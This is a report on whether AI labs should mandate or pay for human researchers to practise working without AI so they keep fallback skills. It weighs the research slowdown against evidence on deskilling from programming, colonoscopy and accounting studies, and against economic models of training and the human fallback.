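# Mandates and incentives for keeping human AI researchers practised when practice slows research

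## What practice means for researchers whose work AI now does

The labs that develop the most capable AI models use those models to do much of their own research. A model can write the code for an experiment, run it, read the results and propose the next one. A researcher who once did all of this by hand now often assigns the work and reviews the results. Someone who spends a year this way may well get better at reviewing, but does few experiments of their own, and people learn to tell good experiments from bad ones in large part by doing them. Setting time aside to maintain that ability reduces research output now, and a lab that does so may fall behind a lab that doesn't. Aviation, medicine and the military have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, through advice, rules and money.

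*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how far the shift had gone at the lab that makes the Claude models. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. In the transcripts, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input had grown from about 10 to about 21 in six months, and the share of transcripts that involved designing or planning code had risen from 1% to 10%. More than half of the respondents still said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work.

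Those figures are probably a minimum, since they describe models that Anthropic has long since replaced. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'*, from November 2026, quotes Addy Osmani, an Anthropic engineer, who writes that nothing in his daily routine forces him to think critically "now that so much of my work runs through agents". Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

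Labs still need people who can judge whether a result means what it appears to mean, notice errors, and decide which outputs to rely on and how much to check the rest. They also need people who could take over if a lab had to withdraw a system. One security engineer at Anthropic described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem with it. Having a second AI check the work helps with ordinary mistakes, but it helps less when the doubt is about the AI itself, because two similar models may share a fault.

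Here, practice means research work that a person does without AI doing the substance of it, in order to keep a skill. An afternoon's work still counts as practice if the researcher asks an AI for the name of a function, but not if the AI designs the experiment. Fallback skill is how well a person can do or judge the work when the AI fails, when it is switched off, or when nobody can tell whether to trust it. The practice share, *p*, is the fraction of a researcher's working time set aside for practice, so *p* = 0.1 means half a day in a five-day week. The failure rate, *π*, is the probability that the AI cannot do a task and a person must. Practice would matter little if fallback skill lasted indefinitely without it, so the report starts with the evidence on whether it does.

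### Learning less in the first place

The best-controlled experiment on programmers tested skill acquisition rather than skill loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio, using written explanations if they wished. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could produce the full correct code on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

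Anthropic, where the trial originated, reports that the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. If the assistant had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The gap was widest on debugging questions, where programmers had to say what was wrong with a piece of code and why. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference is within the range of chance. Shen and Tamkin attribute the unassisted group's better scores to running into more errors and having to fix them without help.

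Screen recordings showed large differences in how people used the assistant.

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
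| Asked for code and explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the scores may reflect differences between the people as much as how they worked. Still, the seven who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the programmers who had no AI. If that held up in a larger trial, researchers could stay practised while using AI as a tutor, provided they did the work themselves.

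Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, and it covered a library that was new to all of them, so the result is weak evidence about whether researchers lose skills they have built over ten years. Experienced programmers did show the effect, though. Anthropic describes the sample as mostly junior, but more than half of the participants reported at least seven years of coding, and the unassisted group scored higher at every level of experience. Research also keeps producing new methods, and a researcher who has only watched an AI apply one of them has no skill in it to fall back on.

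Some participants in the pilot studies used AI despite instructions not to, which matters for any rule about practice. In the first pilot, 35% of those given these instructions used it. In the second, after more explicit warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked compliance from screen recordings.

### Losing a skill already held

The evidence that commentators cite most about people who already had the skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the standard measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish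 centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the data are consistent with either a small loss or a large one. The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

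This was an observational study of past records, so anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues that the heavier workload could have lowered detection through tiredness or haste. Budzyń and colleagues list the suspension as a limitation of their study. They also note that the centres with the best rates beforehand fell furthest, which could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good quarter tends to precede a more ordinary one.

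In the later period, with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already got worse at working without it. But busier lists or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI, and that seems at least as good an explanation.

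Budzyń and Romańczyk said in remarks published by The Hospitalist that the size and consistency of the fall in their study "points to a genuine change in behavior". By December 2025 they were more cautious. Replying to letters in the journal, they and a co-author called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to settle whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also treats the Polish result as an early signal that is open to other explanations.

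A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. (Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.) The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared after adjusting for which doctor did each examination. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but made no lasting difference to their performance.

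The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline may set in during use and fade after the tool is withdrawn. Their trial may also have been a weak test of dependence. AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors' results, so those doctors may never have relied on it, whereas a researcher whose experiments run through AI from start to finish relies on it heavily.

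If the Polish doctors' performance did decline, it did so within three months, and doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience don't forget how to recognise an adenoma that quickly. They might look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to decision support become less motivated and less focused without it. The difference matters to a lab because attention may come back quickly once people know they are on their own, but a forgotten technique needs retraining, and an emergency may not leave time for it.

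Longer exposure to automation seems to be worse for skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied on an automated system (not an AI one) for more than a decade. Once they no longer had the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. This is only one case, but it is close to what a lab would face if it withdrew a model. Airline pilots who fly mostly on autopilot are a better-studied parallel.

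Some loss of skill is not worth preventing. In one of the letters about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" for what happens when a tool reliably takes over part of a task and people practise that part less and give their attention to the rest. In their view, this becomes unsafe only where institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". They want hospitals to schedule periods of work with the AI off, and to measure performance with and without it separately. A hospital or lab that records only the combined output of people and AI cannot tell whether people are getting worse at working without it.

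### What people inside a lab report

Some of Anthropic's staff had independently come to the same worry. The company's report on the survey calls it the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may erode. One respondent worried less about losing personal skills for their own sake than about losing the ability to use AI safely on important work. Another missed what they learned while debugging by hand, when even hours of reading irrelevant documentation helped them understand how the system worked. Some engineers practise deliberately. One said they occasionally work on a problem without Claude even when they know it could solve it, explaining, "It helps me keep myself sharp."

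Others at the company saw little to worry about. One conceded that their engineering skills were atrophying, but thought that the skills "could come back if they ever needed to". Another rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that coding will return to the way it was before AI. It probably won't, but the paradox remains, because a lab that never again needs a person to write its training code by hand may still need one who can tell that the code is wrong. The claim that skills come back when needed can be tested. The Norwegian trial weakly supports it, and the evidence from the accountants counts against it.

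Anthropic knew who its respondents were, many of them had volunteered, and nobody tested their skills, so the survey is evidence of what staff believe. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), a later survey, software developers said that with AI they spent less time stepping through code with a debugger, read less documentation, had less control over design, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They also reported practically no change in how often they found and fixed bugs or solved hard problems independently. Only a test without the AI could show whether their skills are intact or whether they still fix the bugs while the AI does the tracing that used to teach them how.

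None of these studies measures the skills of alignment researchers, the people who work on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Anthropic's usage data include an alignment and safety team, but they record only what the team used Claude for, not how well its members work without it. That would be harder to measure than a doctor's skill at colonoscopy, where each procedure either finds an adenoma or doesn't and hospitals do thousands a year. A judgement that an experiment was designed to answer the wrong question may take months to prove right, and there is no agreed way to score it. The case for keeping these researchers practised therefore relies on analogy with programmers, doctors and accountants, and on the reasoning behind the paradox of supervision.

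Anthropic ended its report by saying that it expected to share "more concrete plans" in 2026, on matters including professional development and how to work well with AI. The practice its engineers described was a habit they had taken up themselves. An engineer who solves a problem by hand when Claude could have solved it faster gets less done that day. If Claude ever fails at something important, the engineer's skill will mostly benefit the lab and people outside it. This leaves open who would accept the lost output, and why.

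## What practice costs a lab and its researchers

Practice, such as debugging by hand, takes up hours that researchers could spend directing AI agents. It also uses computing power if it involves running experiments. Projects can stall when someone they depend on is practising. People who are used to working with AI often dislike working without it, so a lab may have to pay them extra to practise, or check that they are really practising.

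A researcher who spends a morning without agents may also lose the work the agents would have done, because agents often can't carry on alone. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human total. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

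One absent researcher can therefore hold up several pieces of work at once, though the delay depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates as 79% for watching over training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A researcher whose agents are watching a training run can probably leave them for an afternoon. Researchers could also practise while they wait for an agent to finish.

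Spare computing power is harder to find. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run a new model, Astra, and the chips allocated to experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of the drop. In a lab like that, a practice experiment displaces another experiment, though it can be small and may still produce a useful result. Researchers who work without their agents also free some computing power. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which differ from its own costs.

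### How many days a year

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. It is an illustration, with assumed values, and not a forecast for any lab. Suppose that research speed varies with the hours people work, raised to a power *a*, while everything else stays the same. If *a* = 1, a tenth fewer hours makes research a tenth slower. If *a* = 0, the hours make no difference. A lab that sets aside a practice share *p* then works at this fraction of its former speed:

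speed = (1 − p)^a

With *p* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.3, speed is 0.9^0.3, or about 0.969. Research runs 3.1% slower, so the lab loses about 11 days a year. Other values give the following losses, in days a year.

| Practice share | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.55 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (a quarter of a day a week) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.1 (half a day a week) | 4 | 11 | 21 | 36 |
| 0.2 (one day a week) | 8 | 24 | 42 | 73 |

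The formula counts practice hours as producing nothing, which is too pessimistic if people practise on real projects. Suppose an hour of work by hand yields a quarter as much as an hour with AI. Half a day of practice a week then reduces the lab's useful human hours by only 7.5%, and with *a* = 0.3 the loss falls from 11 days to about 8. The formula also leaves out the computing power that practice uses. If practice took a tenth of both the human hours and the computing power and produced nothing, research would be roughly 10% slower, whatever the relative weight of the two in the formula.

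One way to judge an 11-day delay in AI is by its effect on a model's time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, so 11 days is a tenth of a doubling. If a lab on that trend would otherwise have had a model with a horizon of 27 hours, about the longest that METR finds for public models, the delay would reduce the horizon to about 25 hours. With *a* = 1, it would be about 21 hours.

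The doubling time depends on the tasks and the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The 11 days are roughly a tenth of the doubling time on either figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

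The comparison may exaggerate the loss, since some of the trend comes from labs buying more chips, which practice does not slow. It could also understate the loss, because labs use each model to help build the next, so a lab that gets a model late also starts using it for that work late. Both corrections are hard to estimate, but they are probably smaller than the uncertainty about *a*.

### Whether people or chips are the limit

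Published work bears on *a* only indirectly. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes both people and AI, and compute is the computing power used for research. The 0.55 can stand in for *a* if human and AI labour shrink by the same proportion, as they would if every agent needed a person to direct it. A lab whose researchers practised for half a day a week would then lose 21 days of progress a year.

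Practice would slow research much less if agents kept working at the same rate whatever people did. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 to 1 makes people about a quarter of the labour, if an agent's hour is crudely counted as equal to a person's. Taking away a tenth of people's hours would then slow research by 1.3%, or about five days a year.

A survey in OpenAI's November report allows another rough guess. The median researcher would have accepted losing 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep coding agents, EconoTimes reports. If those two losses would hurt research equally, and progress follows a formula like Greenblatt's with exponents that add up to one, then the exponent on headcount is about 0.41, and half a day of practice a week sets research back by about 15 days a year. That is a lot to derive from a hypothetical question, and people who imagine losing colleagues may be thinking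 about more than output.

All these guesses assume that a lab can partly make up for lost hours with more compute. Whitfill and Wu tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes. In a second model, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the largest AI models, the elasticity was close to zero, so neither could replace the other.

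With an elasticity near zero, the scarcer input limits how fast research goes. If chips are scarcer, researchers are already queuing for them, so some practice hardly slows research. If people are scarcer, every hour of practice slows research by a full hour's work. In the second model, *a* could therefore be near 0 or near 1, and a lab would have to know which input it was short of to tell which.

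Some researchers expect chips to be the bottleneck in AI research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a person. The main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably hold progress back even then. But the scenario assumes the copies are as skilled as the staff they replace. A lab whose AI is worse than its people at some part of the job could run short of people before it runs short of chips.

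The historical data do not settle the matter, because labs added researchers and chips at the same time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that existing estimates may credit better software with gains that depended on growing compute. It also lists ways around a compute shortage, such as better extrapolation from small experiments. Each would make chips less of a constraint and people's hours more of one.

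Estimates of how much AI speeds up a lab's research are disputed even when they draw on the lab's internal records. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that a lab whose researchers get more done with AI has good reason to buy them more compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. Outsiders can't check either figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

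### Why the cost may fall or rise

As AI takes over more research tasks, fewer of them have to wait for people, so *a* falls and practice slows research less. If AI could do every task, *a* would be zero and people could practise all week without slowing research at all.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, so doing more of one does not make up for doing too little of another. As AI improves, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. But AI also gets through its own tasks faster, so as long as some tasks still need a person, those tasks hold up the rest.

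A made-up example shows how the two effects compete. Leave computing power for experiments aside, and let *w* be the weight of the tasks that only people can do and *r* the amount of AI effort per unit of human effort. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two kinds of task, the exponent on human hours is

a = w / (w + (1 − w)/r)

If people and AI each do half of the tasks and put in equal effort, *a* is 0.5. If AI effort then grows ninefold and the division of tasks stays the same, *a* rises to 0.9. If people instead do only a tenth of the tasks after that growth, *a* is 0.5, and if they do a hundredth, it is about 0.08. Practice will slow research less over time only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough to outweigh its growing speed at the tasks it already does.

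Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, applies similar reasoning to code. If the rest of a researcher's job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far. For example, if the rest originally took half the researcher's time, output can at most double, even if coding takes no time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise identifies a shortage of human labour as one thing that could slow AI research, if agents can help with some parts of the process but not others.

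Judgement seems to be the part of research that AI currently does worst. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

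So *a* is unlikely to be the same for everyone in a lab. An engineer whose agents now write nearly all the code could probably practise for half a day a week with little effect on the lab's pace. If one of the few people who decide which results to believe did the same, it may delay everyone waiting for a decision. Their daily work doesn't count as practice in the sense used here, because they are judging experiments that an AI has designed and run.

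### Whether people will do it

Some of the best evidence on people's willingness to work without AI comes from a METR study of how AI affects developers' speed. METR's first study, using data from early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed more than 800 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each. It paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first study.

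In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the new data gave an unreliable signal. More developers than before were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

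The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study are likely to be the ones that AI helps most. It also distrusts the recorded times of developers who ran several agents at once. If the 18% were right, an hour of work by hand would yield about four-fifths as much as an hour with AI, and practice on real projects would slow research very little. Few researchers at a leading lab in late 2026 are likely to save so little time with AI.

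METR did repeat its study, with 57 people, although The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reported that it could not because developers refused to take part. METR judged that the selection problems affected "a minority share of developers and of tasks". It attributed most of the change to developers expecting more from AI, but thought the cut in pay had probably contributed. The study can't separate the two effects, so it does not show how much extra a lab would have to pay.

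Unlike METR's volunteer developers, a lab's employees have an employer that can make practice part of the job. They would still have some choice over what to practise on, and might hold back the tasks where AI saves them the most time, as METR's developers did. Lab employees probably hand those tasks to AI most often, so the skills involved are the most likely to fade. Some may also use AI when they are meant to be practising without it, as people in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies did.

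METR is considering shorter, more intense experiments, and possibly higher pay, to improve compliance in its own research. A lab could similarly schedule a week of practice every few months instead of half a day each week. A full week is easier to supervise than separate afternoons and is long enough to take an experiment from design to result, but any project that needs the researcher's judgement would have to wait longer for it.

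## When a lab acting alone would pay for practice

A lab that didn't have to worry about rivals would weigh the research time lost to practice against the benefit of having practised researchers. Economists have long studied the same choice in worker training, and their best-known answer is that firms won't pay to teach skills that workers can take to other employers.

In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) distinguishes general training, which makes a worker more productive at any employer, from specific training, which helps only at the firm that provides it. If general training makes someone worth $20,000 a year more, other firms will offer up to $20,000 more, and the employer must match them or lose the worker. Either way, it recovers none of what it spent on the training. Becker concludes that workers pay for general training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn,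 and that firms share the cost only of specific training. *Do Some Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?* calls this one of the central propositions of the theory.

Most of the skills that practice preserves in an AI researcher are general ones, such as telling a real effect from a bug in the evaluation, which are useful at any lab. Knowledge of how one lab's own training code tends to break is specific to that lab, so the lab has a reason to keep it fresh. On Becker's account, researchers who wanted to keep their general skills would accept lower pay for a job that included practice time. There is little sign of this so far. A few Anthropic engineers sometimes solve problems without Claude, but developers in METR's study held back tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

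Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, replied that Becker's result depends on a perfect labour market. Minimum wages, union agreements and the difficulty of changing jobs can compress wages, so that training raises pay by less than it raises productivity. If training adds $20,000 a year to a worker's value but only $12,000 to the wage, the employer keeps the other $8,000 and may find the training worth paying for. A later paper, *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?*, cites considerable evidence that firms do pay for general training, and finds that compressed wages make this more likely but are not necessary.

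Where labs bid for individual researchers, pay probably follows visible skill closely, as in Becker's argument. Fallback skill is harder to see, because a rival lab can read a researcher's papers but can't easily tell whether that person could still design the experiments without AI. If rivals don't pay extra for a skill they can't observe, the current employer keeps more of the skill's value.

### A model of the human fallback

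Whether the skill is valuable enough to the employer to justify practice depends on how often the AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this over two periods, with a firm and workers who share a task with an AI. The AI's capability, *α*, is the share of tasks it completes correctly when it is working. The worker's skill, *s*, is the share the worker would complete correctly alone. The model focuses on workers whom the AI outperforms, so *s* is less than *α*.

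The firm chooses the engagement share, *h*, which is the fraction of the work it routes through the worker instead of leaving it to the AI alone. Engagement is broader than practice, since it includes careful review of the AI's work. Output in each period is

AI working: α + δh(s − α)

AI failed: s

Here *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the worker's involvement pulls output towards the worker's own level. With *α* = 0.5, *s* = 0.25 and *δ* = 0.05, the AI alone completes 50% of tasks correctly, and the worker's full engagement lowers this to 48.75%. The AI fails with probability *π*, in which case the worker completes 25%.

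Engagement costs output now but affects the worker's skill in the next period:

next skill = s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

The learning rate, *φ*, sets how much skill an engaged worker gains, and the erosion rate, *γ*, sets how much a worker loses while the AI does the job. Both effects grow with the gap between the worker and the AI. The model assumes that learning requires both AI successes and failures, because the worker learns from good output but also needs chances to do the task unaided.

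With *φ* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.3 and *π* = 0.45, a worker who starts at 0.25 falls to about 0.21 without engagement and rises to about 0.28 with full engagement. Skill stays constant when the expression in square brackets is zero, which gives

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

The engagement needed to hold skill constant is 0.57 when the AI fails 45% of the time and 0.92 when it fails 5% of the time. People have fewer chances to learn from the failures of a more reliable AI, so they have to be involved in more of the work to maintain their skill.

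Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, applies the formula to several occupations and gets 0.75 for software development and 0.92 for radiology. Bauer chose the inputs to have plausible signs and sizes and did not estimate them, so the figures are illustrations. Bauer also considers a variant in which people learn from checking correct AI output as well as from failures. If checking teaches a fraction *κ* as much as handling a failure, the formula becomes

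h = γ/(φ[κ + π(1 − κ)] + γ)

With the same learning and erosion rates as before, the engagement needed to hold skill constant is as follows.

| Failure rate | Checking teaches nothing (*κ* = 0) | Half as much as a failure (*κ* = 0.5) | As much as a failure (*κ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

The need for more engagement as AI improves depends heavily on how much people learn by reviewing (*κ*). Bauer thinks *κ* is low and cites a study of mammogram readers by Dratsch and colleagues. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. This is good evidence that people check badly, but weaker evidence that they learn little from checking. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who questioned the AI about its code until they understood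 it scored best, though there were only two of them.

The last column also gives a rough way to turn engagement into practice time. Someone who works with the AI switched off has to do the whole task, whether or not the AI would have failed. If people learn as much from each such hour as from handling a failure, and learn nothing from reviewing AI work, the share of time they need to practise to keep their skill constant is *γ*/(*φ* + *γ*). That is 0.375 with these values, or nearly two days a week. For half a day a week to be enough, the learning rate would have to be nine times the erosion rate. Nobody has measured either rate for AI researchers.

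### How much skill the firm wants

A firm that could hold its workers' skill constant might still decide not to. In Singh and colleagues' model, the second of two periods is the last, so the firm has no reason to build skill then and leaves the work to the AI. Skill gained in the first period therefore earns money only when the AI fails in the second. Let *λ* be the number of tasks in a period, *R* the revenue from each task done correctly, *W*(*s*) the market wage for skill *s*, and *β* the weight the firm puts on next period's profit. Subscripts 1 and 2 mark the periods.

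One more unit of skill earns the firm *λRπ₂* in the second period and raises the wage by *W*′, the slope of the wage schedule. Building that unit costs *λRδ*/(*φπ₁* + *γ*) in lost output in the first period, and dividing by *β* converts this into second-period money. The firm's target skill, *s**, is where the gains and costs balance:

W′(s*) = λRπ₂ − λRδ/[β(φπ₁ + γ)]

In the main numerical example, the wage is *s*^1.2, *λR* is 3.65, *β* is 0.95, *δ* is 0.05, and the failure rate falls from 0.45 in the first period to 0.35 in the second. With these values, the target is about 0.25, half the AI's level in the first period. The firm fully engages workers who start below about 0.22 and does not engage those who start above about 0.29. It engages workers in between just enough for them to finish at the target.

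The least skilled get the most practice because they learn most from each unit of it and their extra skill adds least to the wage bill. Singh and colleagues cite a Boston Consulting Group report that Shell has a rule along these lines, requiring early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI on it.

The target falls quickly as the AI becomes more reliable. The next table varies only the second-period failure rate. Beside each target, it lists the engagement that would keep skill constant at that failure rate if people learned only from failures.

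| Failure rate in period 2 | Engagement that holds skill constant | Firm's target skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.57 | So high that everyone gets full engagement |
| 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | None |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | None |

Below a failure rate of about 0.10, the firm would not pay to preserve any skill. For the workers the model covers, who start above a skill of about 0.16, the firm stops paying once the failure rate is below about 0.31, because all of them would then stay above the target without help. An AI that fails less often makes skill harder to keep and also gives the firm less reason to keep it. A more capable AI does not change the target, because *α₂* does not appear in the formula.

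How steeply the target falls depends heavily on the wage schedule. With a wage of *s*^1.2, the target depends on the fifth power of the right-hand side, so small changes in the failure rate change the target a lot. If the wage were *s*², the target would fall only from about 0.46 to 0.27 as the failure rate drops from 0.35 to 0.25.

The cutoff at 0.10 depends on fewer factors. It is the value of *π₂* equal to *δ*/[*β*(*φπ₁* + *γ*)], regardless of the revenue from each task, and no wage schedule in which pay rises with skill can lower it. But it does depend on the cost of engagement, *δ*. If *δ* were 0.1 instead of 0.05, the firm would stop paying for practice at a failure rate of 0.20.

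### When researchers can leave

Singh and colleagues then add a second firm that pays the same wages and let workers choose between the two. Since neither firm can offer higher pay, workers who care about future pay prefer the one that will leave them with more skill. A firm may then engage workers to attract them, even in the last period, when it would engage nobody if its workers could not leave.

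A firm that attracts workers by offering them practice prefers to involve those whose skill is just below the AI's, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill adds most to their future wages. A lab recruiting this way would favour its strongest researchers, whereas a lab that wanted researchers only as a fallback would favour its weakest. The firm also involves workers more when the AI is more capable, because they have more to learn from it. A more reliable AI can increase or decrease their involvement, and in one worked example involvement is highest when the AI fails about half the time.

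The effect depends on how strongly workers respond to the skill a job builds. If they respond weakly, each firm invests no more in training than a firm whose workers can't leave, and usually less, which is Becker's problem. The two firms can also settle into different roles, where one trains workers and the other hires them afterward. In one example, the firm that trains earns 7.47 per worker and the firm that doesn't earns 7.73.

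The main results held in a numerical study where firms could also offer bonuses, so they may apply to labs that compete on pay. It is less clear whether researchers would choose a lab because it kept them practised. Required practice might put off those who dislike working without AI. Researchers would have more reason to want practice if employers tested job candidates without AI and paid more to those who did well.

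If employers don't do this, unaided skill stays hidden and adds little to anyone's wage, so paying for practice does little to help a lab recruit. But the lab has more reason to pay for practice as a fallback, because it can keep practised people without raising their wages.

### Managers with short horizons

Even a lab that would gain from practice in the long run may leave the decision to someone who won't be there to benefit. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who chooses what share of a worker's job, *u*, to give to AI. Some of their symbols clash with those above, so the letters here are different. Output is

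(1 − u)S + u(A + BS − Cu)

where *S* is the worker's skill, *A* is what the AI adds whatever the worker's skill, *B* is how much the worker's skill adds to the AI's usefulness, and *C* makes each further bit of AI use less productive. Skill drifts towards a level that falls as *u* rises. When AI arrives, output jumps because the worker still has the old skill, and then it declines as the skill fades.

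A decision-maker who foresees all this may still adopt AI and end up with lower output than before, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. Telling managers about skill loss therefore does not stop it. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years gives AI 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The worker's skill ends up 14% lower under the manager's choice. With *C* set to 1, which reproduces these figures, long-run output is about 6% lower than without AI under the manager's choice and about 1% lower under the worker's.

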